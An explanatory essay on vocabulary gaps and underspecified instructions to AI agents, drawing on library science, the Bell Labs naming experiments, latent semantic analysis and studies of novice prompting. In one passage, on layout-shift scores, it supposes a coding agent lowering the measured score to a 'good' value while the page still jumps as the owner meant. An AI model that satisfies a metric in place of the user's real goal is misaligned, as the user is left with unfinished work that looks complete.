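# When People Lack the Words to Instruct AI Agents: Vocabulary Gaps, Misspecified Tasks and Ways to Elicit Intent

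## What does it mean to lack the words for a task?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with little supervision between steps. A person starts it with an instruction, usually a sentence or two of ordinary language. The person's intent is the outcome they would accept as right, whether or not they could describe it. The instruction can fail to convey that intent when someone knows what they want but not what it is called, and the agent may then carry out a different task.

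Reference librarians were describing this difficulty in the 1960s, and designers of search systems took it up in the 1980s. Language models have given it a new form. A calculator offers a fixed set of labelled functions, but a language model accepts any sentence, so the user has to work out what to ask for and how to put it. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between a person's first intentions and a prompt that would get a good result. It describes people who face this gulf as not knowing what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what to expect back. A later review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), still counts crossing the gulf as a core challenge for designers.

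It is harder to say how often people get stuck there. *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding* (2026) gathered the experiences of 78 people with "vibe coding", or describing a program to an agent instead of writing it. The difficulty they mentioned most, at 43.6%, was a combined category of misread meaning and trouble composing a prompt. That figure doesn't separate cases where the system misread a good prompt from cases where the person lacked the words to write one. *Vibe coding* (2025), an analysis of about eight and a half hours of video, found expertise in programming and AI essential to working this way. But none of the videos showed a non-programmer, so the study missed the people most likely to lack the words.

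### One complaint, four faults

The owner of an online lamp shop might tell a coding agent to "stop the page jumping". At least four different faults can make a page appear to jump.

If a web page's code does not give an image's width and height, the browser cannot reserve space for the image, and the text below moves down when the image begins to load. *Optimize Cumulative Layout Shift* (2020), a web.dev guide for web developers, recommends stating the dimensions. From a width of 640 and a height of 360, for example, the browser calculates a ratio of 16:9 and can reserve a space of the right shape on any screen.

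A banner can also load at the top after the page has appeared and push everything else down. Setting image dimensions doesn't prevent this. The developer has to reserve space for the banner or lay it over the page so that it takes up no room in the layout.

Fonts can also cause this. Many pages lay out their text in a fallback font, then switch to the shop's own font when it loads. The new font takes up a different amount of room, so the lines move. To prevent this, the developer can load the shop's font earlier, choose a fallback with closer proportions, or tell the browser to use the shop's font only if it is ready at the start.

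In the last case the layout may be stable. Browsers store how far down a page a visitor had scrolled and restore that position when the visitor comes back. Lewis, in *History API*, describes the "unsightly jumps" that often follow, especially when the page's contents have changed. A developer can fix this by switching history.scrollRestoration from "auto" to "manual" and taking over the scrolling, but that will not fix jumps caused by images, banners or fonts.

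A web developer would call the trouble with images, banners and fonts "layout shifts", which Chrome for Developers' *Layout shift culprits* (2025) defines as elements changing position without any action by the user. Developers can measure the problem with a score called Cumulative Layout Shift, which combines how much of the visible page moved with how far it moved; 0.1 or less counts as good. The owner, who doesn't know the term, can only report what the fault looks like. Knowing the term leads a developer to the right manual, though someone must still find out which cause is at work.

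An agent could go wrong even with the right word. The score leaves out movement within half a second of a user's action, such as a click, because visitors are assumed to expect it. web.dev also warns that laboratory tools typically just load the page, so they can miss shifts that happen later as the visitor scrolls. An agent could therefore bring the measured score down to a good value and return a page that still jumps in the way the owner meant.

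An instruction is underspecified when it fits several outcomes and the user would accept only some of them. "Stop the page jumping" is an example. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work in linguistics that treats underspecification as a common feature of human language. Missing details are often harmless, such as which line of code reserves the space for a banner, because the owner does not care about them. They cause trouble when they affect whether the owner would accept the result.

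### Five ways to lack the words

The owner's four words could come out of quite different situations, and they call for different help.

In the simplest case, the owner and the documentation use different words for the same thing. The owner says "jumping" for the movement on the screen that the manual calls "layout shift". The owner's idea is sound and only needs translating. Naming experiments measure this mismatch by counting how rarely two people choose the same word for a thing. Specialists sometimes use the layman's word themselves. *Taking aim at annoying page jumps in Chrome* (Kobes, 2017) announced "scroll anchoring", a feature that keeps the reader's place when a site inserts content above the visible part of the page.

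A word can also have too many meanings. In WordPress' *Page Jumps* (2019), a help page for people who build websites with the software, a page jump is a useful feature that takes visitors who click a link to the matching heading further down. An agent working on a WordPress shop could take "stop the page jumping" as an order to remove those links, and could do so without error. Technical terms are not much clearer here. The help page also calls page jumps "anchor links", which move the reader elsewhere, whereas scroll anchoring in Chrome keeps the reader in place.

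Suppose the problem is the font. The owner sees the lettering change and the paragraph shift slightly, and would immediately recognize this fault among recordings of all four, but doesn't know that developers call it a "flash of unstyled text". The owner says "jumping" because it is the closest word they know. Translation helps little when the owner has no accurate word to translate, but a demonstration might work. Kobes' announcement included one, a comparison of a page with and without scroll anchoring.

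The owner may also not know that there is a choice to make. When adverts come in different heights, web.dev describes a trade-off between reserving a large space, which leaves a gap whenever a smaller advert loads, and reserving a small one, which allows some movement on the page. The font involves a trade-off too, because if the browser uses the shop's font only when it is ready at the start, the text stays put but some visitors will see a plainer typeface. An owner who paid a designer for the shop's typeface would have a firm view on this, but won't mention it in the instruction if nobody has explained the choice.

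People may not know what they want even when they are told the options. The owner may compare the blank gap with the small jump and not know which is worse. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish intents that a person has formed but not expressed from intents that the person has not yet formed. In their example, someone asks a language model for a personal essay and then for "maybe a unique tone", but has no idea what kind when asked. One draft is too intimate and the next too distant. It takes several more turns to become clear that the person wanted something personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

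Kim and colleagues model this formally. I₀ is the set of requirements the user has in mind at the start, and Iₜ is the set after t turns of conversation. They assume the set can only grow, so I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T. At each turn there is also a set R(Iₜ) of refinements that the user has not thought of but would adopt on seeing them. The user can state only what is in Iₜ. A user who has decided only that a poem should include a pet therefore cannot answer "what type of pet?", but may respond to a draft with a cat in it by saying "yes, a cat". The model assumes that the user already had a latent preference for cats. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may instead form preferences from what the system shows them, which would give the system more influence over the result, and that people also change their minds.

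All of this differs from omission, which means leaving out a detail one knows and could state. The owner may have noticed that the page jumps only when a customer goes back from a lamp to the list of lamps, but not thought it worth typing. That detail nearly identifies the restored scroll position as the cause, and one question would probably elicit it. *Unknown Knowns* (2011), a one-page paper on how software analysts learn what customers need, makes a similar distinction. A customer may keep knowledge back on purpose or by accident, may try to share it but be unable to articulate it, or may not realise they have it.

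The agent can't tell these cases apart, because it receives the same four words each time. But the difference matters a good deal to researchers. An experiment that deletes a detail from a complete instruction creates an omission, because somebody still has the words for that detail and can supply them on request. A remedy that works well in such an experiment may work much worse for an owner who never had the words.

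### From a vague dissatisfaction to a request

People do not stay in one of these situations. They may start with a feeling, work some of it into words and then trim the words to suit whoever is listening. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described that passage, drawing on long taped interviews with librarians and information specialists. He set out four levels of a question:

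1. The visceral need is the actual, unexpressed one. It may be only a vague dissatisfaction, and it is probably impossible to put into language.
2. The conscious need is a description in the person's head of an ill-defined area of indecision. Spoken aloud to a colleague, it tends to come out ambiguous and rambling.
3. The formalized need is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms.
4. The compromised need is the question as the person presents it to the system, recast to fit what they expect the system's files to deliver.

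The shop owner might begin with a sense that the site feels poorly made. That becomes "things move about, it's annoying, mostly on my phone", and then "on the product pages the text moves down after people have started reading". The agent receives only "stop the page jumping". Leaving the product pages out of that instruction is an omission. The owner has a harder problem if they never get past the feeling that the site is poorly made.

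A compromised question can sound specific. Taylor observed that people who do not know the librarian well tend to open with a definite request, even for a particular item. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into work on a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. An owner does the same thing by telling the agent to "compress the images" because images seem like the sort of thing an agent can fix. This request is arguably worse than the vague one because nothing about it suggests that anything is missing.

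Taylor made a related distinction between a command and a question. A command is a request for a specific thing that the person assumes will meet their need. Once they receive it, the exchange ends and they count as satisfied "by definition". A question describes an area of doubt and stays open to negotiation. Instructions to agents are phrased as commands, but many are questions in Taylor's sense.

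The fourth level, where people fit their question to the system, still applies to language models. Unlike a card catalogue, a model will take any wording. But Subramonyam and colleagues argue that users lack an adequate mental picture of how these models work, so people now fit their words to what they guess about the model.

Taylor offered the levels as convenient points along a continuum. He did not measure them, and he wrote that no quantitative data about the process existed. The levels also fit some situations better than others because they start from dissatisfaction, and an owner who does not know that fonts involve a choice has no dissatisfaction about fonts.

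### Describing the problem instead of the request

If the difficulty begins with the visceral need, better handling of the final wording can only partly solve it. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, reached that conclusion about search systems, starting from the premise that information needs "are not in principle precisely specifiable". ASK stands for "anomalous state of knowledge". The anomaly is the inadequacy a person recognises in their knowledge when they don't know enough to solve a problem. They generally cannot say exactly what would resolve it, because saying so would take the knowledge they are missing.

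Belkin and colleagues criticized the "best match" principle behind the search systems of the time, which was to return the document whose description most closely resembled the request. They thought it rested on two untenable assumptions. The first is that users can specify what they require. If a user does not mention a concept, it cannot count in the matching, however much it matters. The second is that a request and a document are the same kind of text, but a document sets out what its author knows, while a request comes from what the user does not know. The shop owner needs the page about aspect ratios and reserved space, but lacks those terms because they do not yet understand the subject the page explains. The closest match for "page jumping" may well be the help page on anchor links instead.

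Belkin and colleagues proposed that the system should ask users to describe their problem rather than make a request. Taylor had noted that library users often "cannot define what they want, but they can discuss why they need it". In the proposed design, the user begins by writing two or three paragraphs about the problem. A program turns these into a network of associated words and picks a search method that suits the network's shape. It then shows the user a text, explains why it chose that text, and revises the network or the method according to the user's reaction. A shop owner who described a website problem this way might write that customers go back from a lamp to the list, lose their place and leave, which is nearly a diagnosis even though it uses no technical words.

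The thesis may carry over only partly from finding information to getting a task done. Even under the original theory, people can sometimes specify exactly what they need.

[Correction: the paragraph directly above is garbled and should be deleted. The next paragraph replaces it.]

Belkin and colleagues' thesis about finding information applies only partly to getting a task done. They were writing about gaps in knowledge, and they accepted that people can sometimes specify exactly what they need. The shop owner needs the page to stay still and can check that by looking, without learning about aspect ratios. When the owner has a different word, an ambiguous word or no word, the intent is definite and only the description fails. The thesis applies more strongly when the owner does not know of a choice or has not made it, because the outcome is still open.

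For a design study reported in the second part of *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) interviewed 27 people, most of them about to have a literature search done at the University of London. They asked each person one open question about their research, the problem behind the search and the information they hoped to find. They also used eight written queries from the search service's files. A program scored pairs of words by how close together they appeared: 50 points for neighbours, 33 for words elsewhere in the same sentence and 25 for words in adjacent sentences. It added up each pair's scores over the whole text, and the researchers drew the forty strongest links as a map, which they sent to the person interviewed. Questionnaires came back from 63% of the 27, who generally found the maps adequate, though some links seemed too weak.

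The study's best-known claim is that only two of the 35 subjects had needs for which best-match retrieval would be "intuitively appropriate". The researchers made this judgement themselves, and their subjects had research problems, so they were more likely than most people to have open-ended needs. The study also did not test retrieval, so it could not show that a description of the problem finds better documents than a request does. Belkin and colleagues concluded that a system that used such descriptions was "at least feasible".

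Later evidence is mixed. Ten years on, Oddy found that the structures of users' problem statements and of document abstracts did not match very well, partly because people describing a problem kept to its topic and neglected the rest of their situation. In 2003, researchers at McGill University interviewed 59 undergraduates who had just chosen an essay topic. The students listed search terms, worked through a series of drawing, ranking and narrowing exercises, and listed terms again. Only 8% preferred their first list, 30% preferred their last, and the rest preferred something from in between. The number of students whose topic statement had no discernible essay structure fell from 24 at the start to one at the end.

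The students' first words were evidently a poor guide to what they ended up wanting. But the study had no comparison group, and up to an hour of guided narrowing may have formed the students' needs as much as uncovered them. We therefore can't tell from the study whether a student lacked the words or had not yet decided what they wanted.

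## How rarely do two people choose the same word?

Naming experiments avoid the problem with the McGill interviews. The experimenter picks one thing, shows or describes it to many people, and asks what they would call it, so any disagreement is about the name.

At Bell Laboratories, George Furnas, Thomas Landauer, Louis Gomez and Susan Dumais ran the best-known experiments of this kind. They wanted to know how far a computer could infer users' meaning from the words they typed. Computers of the time commonly accepted only one word for each command or file, chosen by the designer. The group published a long statistical analysis in 1983. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) then reported in *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* that two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time in all five domains they had studied. A system that accepts only its designer's favourite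 word would therefore fail 80% to 90% of the time in many common situations.

### What the Bell group collected

The 1983 analysis used four collections of answers, which the group deliberately made very different from each other.

The editing collection comes closest to instructing an agent. Forty-eight secretarial and high-school students looked at text on which an author had marked corrections, and wrote instructions for another typist. The corrections combined five operations (insert, delete, move, change and transpose) with five units of text, from blanks to paragraphs, making 25 kinds that each appeared twice. The researchers kept only the main verb or verb phrase of each instruction. The students preferred "omit" for deleting and "add" for inserting. The most popular text editor at Bell Laboratories used the students' favourite word for only one of the 25 kinds.

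For the common objects, 337 students at New York University described 50 things, including cities, animals, clothes and household items, so that another person or a computer could guess each one. They could write anything except the thing's name. The researchers removed word endings and words such as "the" and "of", then kept the first word left in each description.

Thirty homemakers in New Jersey classified 64 items from a swap-and-sale bulletin board. They completed sentences of the form "All ___ are ___", so red Delicious apples for sale became "apples", then "fruit", then "food". The analysis used the first and most specific category, which could be a short phrase.

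The last collection came from 24 cooks, who each spent five to ten hours choosing index words for 188 main-course recipes. Eight taught cooking classes, eight were experienced home cooks and eight were novices. They gave each recipe at least three key words, and the analysis used only the first.

Keeping only the first word discards a lot of information. If one student described a lime as "small and green" and another as "green and sour", they would count as disagreeing even though both used "green". But a user of a keyword system in 1983 would often have typed just one word, and the group wanted to know how well such a system would work.

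### The repeat rate

The group measured agreement with a statistic called the repeat rate, the probability that two people independently produce the same word for the same object. If pᵢ is the share of people who use word i, the repeat rate r is

r = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + … = Σ pᵢ²

Suppose that 30% of shop owners call a fault on their website "jumping", 20% say "shifting", 20% "moving", 20% "flickering" and 10% "bouncing". The probability that two owners picked at random both say "jumping" is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Adding the probabilities for the other words gives 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.22. Two owners would choose the same word slightly more than one time in five, even though only five words are in use.

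The repeat rate also limits how well any single name can do. Call the share of the most popular word p_max. Its square is one of the terms in the sum, and no term is negative, so p_max² ≤ r. Taking square roots gives

p_max ≤ √r

In the example, √0.22 is about 0.47, so no name could match more than 47% of owners. The best name actually matches 30%, because the bound is loose when several words are popular. The best name's success rate is also at least the repeat rate, r. No pᵢ is larger than p_max, so Σ pᵢ² is at most p_max × Σ pᵢ, which equals p_max. A designer who knows only how often pairs of people agree can therefore tell that the best name's success rate lies between r and √r.

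Researchers have only a sample of people, so they need to correct for the fact that squaring the shares counts each answer as agreeing with itself. If ten owners had given the words above in the same proportions, only six of the 45 possible pairs of owners would agree. That is 13%, compared with the 22% found by squaring the shares. The Bell group made this correction, but some later studies did not.

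### One name, then several

To find out how often a designer's name would match a user's word, the group treated the designer as one more person drawn from the same population. The chance of a match is then the repeat rate, which ranged from 7% to 18%. The editing data appear twice in the table, once for all 25 kinds of correction and once for the five operations regardless of the unit of text.

| Collection | One designer's name | Best single name | Best three names | Every word recognised, three guesses |
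|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, 5 operations | 7% | 15–27% | 37–38% | 83–88% |
| Editing, 25 kinds | 11% | 19–32% | 42–49% | 40–53% |
| Common objects | 12% | 26–33% | 42–48% | 58–88% |
| Swap-and-sale items | 14% | 26–35% | 45–59% | 47–96% |
| Recipes | 18% | 31–42% | 58–67% | 26–46% |

The figures are ranges because it is hard to estimate how well the best choice would do with new people. The group got the lower figures by picking names using half the answers and testing them on the other half. The upper figures are deliberately optimistic. Those for the best single name come from the square-root bound, and those in the other columns are calculated as if the answers collected matched the whole population exactly.

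Asking a few dozen people for a name and choosing the most popular one roughly doubles the success rate, which is worth the effort. That name still fails most of the time, and no other single name could do better.

Expertise did not improve agreement either. Cooking teachers who chose index words for other experts matched each other with a probability of only 0.11, compared with 0.32 for novices choosing words for novices. When the teachers chose words for novices, they matched the novices' own words with a probability of 0.21. Each subgroup had only four cooks, so the ranking may be partly due to chance, but nothing in the data suggests that expertise helps people choose names others would think of. *The Development and Validation of a User's Model for Interactive Text Editing* (Folley, 1982) describes a similar result from Jackson and Tschirgi, who asked novices and experts to name computer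 commands and found very little agreement within either group or between them.

Even the same person often chose different words. When the same kind of correction came up a second time, a typist used the same verb with a probability of 0.34. For two different typists, the probability was 0.08, or 0.11 in the group's summary table. A system that learned one user's vocabulary would therefore have an advantage, but it still couldn't reliably predict the user's next word for something from the last one.

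The obvious remedy is for the system to accept extra names, called aliases, for each object. Three well-chosen names per object would cover between 37% and 67% of users' words, but each further name would add less. For the common objects, even 15 names each would miss 20% to 40% of the words people used, because so many of those words were rare, with more than 340 appearing only once.

Designers often make things worse by insisting that no two objects share a name. This prevents confusion once people have learned the names, but each popular word can then name only one object. For the recipes, the rule cut the success rate of a designer's name from 18% to 9%, and that of the best name from 31% to 11%.

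### Starting from the user's word

Aliases deal with synonymy, where several words refer to one thing. The Bell group also measured polysemy, where one word refers to several things. They reversed the same formula to find the probability that two uses of a word refer to the same object. This probability was 62% for the swap-and-sale items and 52% for the common objects, but only 15% for the 25 kinds of correction and 13% for the recipes.

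In the editing data, people used the verb "change" 60 times for replacing text, 41 times for transposing it, 30 times each for inserting and moving it, and 22 times for deleting it. A program that always took "change" to mean "replace" would be right 60 times out of 183, or 33% of the time. With three guesses, it could include the right operation 72% of the time. "Reverse", by contrast, occurred 27 times and always meant transposing.

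Similar objects are especially hard to tell apart by name. The group took pairs of recipes and measured how likely two uses of the same word were to refer to the same recipe in the pair. The probability was 0.91 for random pairs and 0.73 for pairs that people had judged similar.

The group therefore proposed starting from the user's words instead of from a list of objects. The system would record every word people typed and what they turned out to mean by it. When someone typed a word, it would look up the likeliest meanings and let the user choose from the top three. Furnas and colleagues later called the underlying idea "unlimited aliasing".

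This works better because a keyword system can either guess wrongly or fail to recognise a word and make no guess, and the second kind of failure was very common. In three of the collections, a system that knew only as many words as it had objects would have recognised less than half of what people typed, whichever words it knew. Rare words were also slightly more precise than common ones. The correlation between how often people used a word and how reliably it pointed to one object ran from −0.16 to −0.30, which is weak but means that a larger vocabulary need not make the guesses worse.

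In the last column of the table, the 83% to 88% for editing operations is less impressive than it looks, because three random guesses among five operations would succeed 60% of the time. The result for common objects means more, since three random guesses among 50 objects would succeed only 6% of the time. For the recipes, three good names per object scored higher than recognising every word, but the three-name scheme could return any number of recipes for a popular word, while the other returned at most three. The calculations also assume that users always pick the right item from the list, which may not hold when they could not have named the item themselves.

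### Trying it on real users

These results were all calculated from collected words, but *All the right words* (Gomez, Lochbaum and Landauer, 1990) tested the idea in two experiments in which people searched for particular items with a simple keyword system. Greatly increasing the number of names for each item markedly improved people's success. The introduction to the 1987 paper, quoted in *Topic Maps and the "Vocabulary Problem"* (Durusau, 2010), puts the gain from rich lists of aliases at a factor of three to five.

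At the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984) developed an email program by adapting it to what its users typed. They asked 67 people who had never used email to do eight small tasks with whatever commands seemed natural. The instructions avoided suggesting commands, so one task was to "get rid of any memo which is about morale". An early participant tried "destroy", "erase", "throw away" and "clear", and the program rejected them all. A hidden operator could translate commands that the program did not recognise. Between sessions, the researchers revised the program to accept more of what people had typed.

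The first version could recognise 7% of all the commands that participants produced, and the final version 76%. The second figure is a little high because it includes the commands the researchers used to build that version. But each new participant also provided a fresh test, and the average success rate rose from 3% for people who used the first version to 80% for those who used the last.

Much of the improvement came from a few synonyms. A third of all commands needed one of the three most popular synonyms for some item. The fourth and fifth were needed for 5% of commands, and all the rest for 1%. A mail program does only a few things, which may be why a short list worked so much better here than it would have for the Bell group's common objects. Other gains had little to do with synonyms. For 26% of commands, the program had to let people pick out a message by its sender, title or other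 heading, because recognizing every synonym for "delete" would not identify which memo to delete.

A developer might now ask a language model to write the list of aliases. The list could miss much of the variety in people's word choices, since different models tend to give the same answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to requests such as naming a tree, and their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories.

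### Measuring it again with programmers

Programmers name the values and functions in their code, and other programmers have to understand those names. In *How Developers Choose Names* (2021), Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues set out to repeat the Bell measurements with such names. In their main experiment, 234 students and professional developers read about programming problems, such as a mouse searching a maze for cheese, and made up names for parts of the program.

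When experimenters describe something in words, they also suggest what to call it. Programmers write names in English, so Feitelson and colleagues dealt with this by recruiting Hebrew speakers and giving many of them the description in Hebrew. One problem involved points earned with a credit card. When an English description called these "benefits", practically everyone put "benefit" in the name. A Hebrew description produced "treat", "gift" and "bonus" as well. People borrow the words in front of them, so a shop owner would probably use the term "layout shift" after reading a page about it, but not after only looking at the shop.

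Across 47 sets of answers, the median probability that two developers would choose the same name was 6.9%. The probabilities ranged from about 2.5% to 64.6%. The highest was for the structure that described the maze, which 28 of 35 people gave the same name because the Hebrew word had one obvious translation.

Two later studies used different methods and found similar results. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) replaced key words in the descriptions with emojis, and the median chance that two people chose the same name was 4.9%. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024), Alpern, Lazer and colleagues showed people working code with single letters in place of names and asked for better names. They tested 71 participants on a program written for the experiment, then 45 on code from public repositories. The median across both was 6.0%.

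Even these low figures are slightly too high, because the formula in these studies counts each answer as matching itself. In the emoji study, 41 people gave 41 different names for one function, and the formula still put the chance of agreement at 2.4%. With 45 answers, removing the self-matches lowers an estimate of 6.9% to about 4.8%. However, most of the names contained several words, and two names matched only if they were identical apart from spelling mistakes, which made agreement less likely. The results therefore do not show that programmers agree less than the Bell typists did, but they do show that agreement was low across different decades, professions and methods.

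Whole requests vary too. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) describes a collection in which 263 people read short accounts of 100 information needs and wrote the search query they would start with. They produced 10,835 queries, of which 5,744 were distinct after the researchers standardized trivial variations. People agree more when they are naming a familiar thing they can see, but their answers still vary somewhat. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) draws on a set of 25,000 objects in photographs, each named by about 35 people. The average object received 5.7 different names, and more than 90% received more than one. These counts don't show how often two people chose the same name, since most people may have used one name and only a few used the others.

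### Disagreeing about what to mention

Alpern and colleagues broke each name down into the ideas it expressed, and found that people differed in which ideas they included as well as in the words they used for them. One value in their program was the number of points a contestant earns for each correct answer in a quiz. Nearly everyone (95%) included the idea of a score, writing it as "score", "points" or "pts". But some people attached the score to the question and others to the answer, and nobody mentioned both. Many specified that the answer had to be correct, but many others left that out.

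A list of synonyms would help with "score" and "points", but not with "question" and "answer", which mean different things and reflect two ways of looking at the same value. The people who left out "correct" presumably knew that wrong answers earn nothing and saw no need to say so. The shop owner similarly left the product pages out of the instruction, perhaps without noticing.

People were much better at understanding names than at reproducing them. When Feitelson and colleagues showed participants a function called "arrangeFilesByName", 98 of 100 agreed that it sorts a list of files. They agreed less on details. Given a function called "pay" that takes hours and a rate, 49 people thought it calculates the wages and 36 thought it transfers the money. Only one mentioned both possibilities. For a function that resizes an image by a "factor", 30% said specifically that it makes the image larger,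 and three people said that it makes it smaller. People who feel they have understood a name have no reason to ask about it, and Feitelson and colleagues warn that differences like these can lead to bugs.

### How far the measurements reach

A low repeat rate describes a first attempt by somebody with no training, and does not show that unfamiliar names are hard to learn. Landauer, Galotti and Hartwell tested this in *Natural command names and initial learning* (1983). After a first study of how typists wrote their instructions, a second had typists with no computer experience spend two hours learning a very small text editor. Some versions used the most common verbs from the first study, and others used less natural names. This made little difference to how well people did, and even random, unrelated words did little or no harm. Having different names for operations that the user had to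 type in different ways helped a great deal.

So people can learn a few odd names quickly. Landauer and his co-authors note that they tested only the early learning of a small set of commands, and Folley adds that the result may not hold when people have to remember the names for a long time. People also need a list to learn from and some practice. A lamp shop owner who asks an agent to fix a fault has no such list, and may need the term "layout shift" only once.

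The Bell experiments also covered only people who had a clear target. The researchers knew that users sometimes have no definite object in mind, but left those cases out because they are hard to produce on purpose and success is hard to judge. The repeat rate therefore measures the vocabulary gap of an owner who knows exactly what is wrong but uses a different word for it. It doesn't measure how often people haven't decided what they want.

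The laboratory measurements differ most from ordinary communication in being restricted to single words. The New York students' full descriptions averaged eight words. Twenty-five other people, mostly Bell employees, each read 150 of them and guessed the thing described, without a list of possible answers. They were right about 80% of the time. A computer given only the first word of each description and the best possible table of what people mean by that word would have been right between 43% and 69% of the time with one guess, even when choosing from just 50 objects.

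The students were also much like someone who has no word for a thing, because they were not allowed to use its name. About 60% of their descriptions named a broader category and added some details. About 20% gave examples, such as "Harley" and "Suzuki" for a motorcycle. However, the things were common, and the readers knew the words for them. An obscure fault in a web page would be harder to describe and harder to recognise from a description.

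The descriptions were not precise. Most of them fitted a whole range of things, so the readers must have supplied something of their own. The Bell group thought that part of it was a sense of what people are likely to be talking about. Someone who hears of a tall building in midtown Manhattan will guess the Empire State Building, though many other buildings fit. Bayes' rule expresses this as

P(object | word) ∝ P(word | object) × P(object)

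The object a person most likely means by a word depends on how often people use that word for the object and how often they want the object. In the Bell data, "green" was the first word for a lime 18 times and for a pear seven times, so a lime is the better guess if people want both equally often. If they wanted pears three times as often, the weights would be 18 × 1 = 18 for the lime and 7 × 3 = 21 for the pear, making the pear the better guess.

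The group doubted that the readers' success depended much on grammar. They suspected it came largely from statistical knowledge of which things are likely and which words people use for them, and that a machine could have this knowledge without a very intelligent understanding of language.

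## Is wording still the problem when the listener is a language model?

Three of the four Bell researchers, Dumais, Furnas and Landauer, later worked with two university researchers to build this kind of statistical knowledge into latent semantic analysis, a method that treats words as similar if they occur in similar texts. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) presented it as a remedy for searches that fail because the searcher and the author chose different words. It derives these relationships from the texts, so nobody has to write a list of aliases.

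A shop owner can now say "jumping", "shifting" or "moving" to a language model agent and reasonably expect it to recognise the same complaint. But instructions still fail. People without training may still use words that the model handles badly, or their words may be good enough but leave out facts that the model needs.

### From matching words to reading them in context

In *Information Retrieval*, Dumais demonstrates latent semantic analysis on nine titles of technical reports. Five are about people using computers and four are about graph theory. For the search "human computer interaction", a system that matches exact words finds three of the five relevant titles. It misses one about a "user interface management system" and one about "user-perceived response time", because neither contains any of the search words.

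Latent semantic analysis takes four steps:

1. Count how often each word occurs in each text. The counts form a matrix X, with a row for every word and a column for every text.
2. Split the matrix into three, X = T S Dᵀ, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. This expresses the counts as a sum of separate patterns of word use. T shows how strongly each word belongs to each pattern, D does the same for each text, and the diagonal of S gives the size of each pattern.
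3. Keep the k largest patterns and drop the rest. The result is the closest approximation to X, measured by squared error, that k patterns allow.
4. Treat every word and every text as a point in a space with k dimensions. Place the search at the average position of its words, and return the texts that lie in nearly the same direction.

Dumais represented the nine titles in two dimensions. The title about user-perceived response time shares "user", "response" and "time" with the title of a survey about computer systems. This puts the two titles close together, so a search that mentions computers can find both, although only the second contains "computer". In the example, the search finds all five relevant titles and none about graph theory.

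Landauer and Dumais use three houses to explain how dropping patterns can reveal more about words. Someone estimates that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. If the houses stand on one straight road, those estimates can't be right, because the two shorter distances must add up to the longest. Adjusting them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9 improves all three. Similarly, "overweight" and "corpulent" rarely occur together, since a writer usually picks one of them, so a simple count of shared sentences makes them look unrelated. But they occur alongside many of the same other words, and fitting the whole vocabulary into fewer dimensions moves them closer together. On 80 synonym questions from a test of English, the method scored 64.4%, almost exactly the average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries.

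The gains in search were smaller. Deerwester and colleagues compared their method, using about 100 dimensions, with exact matching on two collections. On 1,033 medical abstracts, the average share of retrieved documents that were relevant rose from 45% to 51%. On 1,460 abstracts in information science, the share was 11% for both methods. The medical result may overstate the method's advantage, because the collection apparently came from keyword searches on the test questions, which would make its topics unusually easy to separate.

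Words with several meanings remained a problem for latent semantic analysis because it represents each word as a single point. The point for "bank" is a weighted average of the word's meanings, and may not be close to any of them. Deerwester and colleagues wanted to represent such words with several points but had not found a satisfactory way to do it.

A language model starts with a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and its layers then adjust those numbers according to the surrounding text, so a word is not tied to one point. "Bank", for example, ends up with different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". The model also uses word order, which latent semantic analysis ignores, so it can distinguish text that moves an image from an image that moves text.

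This should solve most of the lamp shop owner's trouble when the owner and the manual use different words for the same thing. It also helps with an ambiguous word if the rest of the message makes the meaning clear. If the owner writes "the page jumps when the pictures load", the model is unlikely to remove the links that take visitors down the page. "Stop the page jumping" gives the model much less context.

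An owner who has no word for a fault can describe it at length and hope the model recognises it, as the Bell employees recognised common objects from descriptions. That depends on the owner noticing the right details and thinking to write them down. The model's ability to read in context does not help much if the owner doesn't know that fonts involve a choice, or hasn't decided whether a blank gap is worse than a small jump. The instruction then contains no preference, though the model may guess one.

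Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) point out in *What It Wants Me To Say* that a language model will interpret a much wider range of phrasings than older systems do, which makes it harder for people to learn which ones work. A language model may act on a misreading that the user cannot see, where an older system would have rejected the request.

### Wrong words or missing facts

Beginning programmers often blame their vocabulary when a model writes the wrong code, and many teachers agree. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the problem is students' vocabulary or that they leave out necessary facts.

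The study used 1,749 prompts that 80 students had written in early 2023, after taking exactly one programming course. Each student saw the name and inputs of a small program, along with three to five examples of what it should return, and then described the program in words. The model code-davinci-002 wrote code from the name, inputs and description, without seeing the examples. If the code failed, the student could revise the description or give up. The examples showed students what the program should do without describing it, so they had to find their own words for a definite goal, much as in the naming experiments.

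One task was to calculate a grocery bill with sales tax. A student correctly explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add them up and apply the tax, but the code failed because the examples were rounded to the nearest cent and the student hadn't mentioned this. The code worked after the student added that if the result had more than two decimal places, the program should "shorten it to two decimal places". The student had left out a necessary detail, but could supply it in everyday language without using the word "round".

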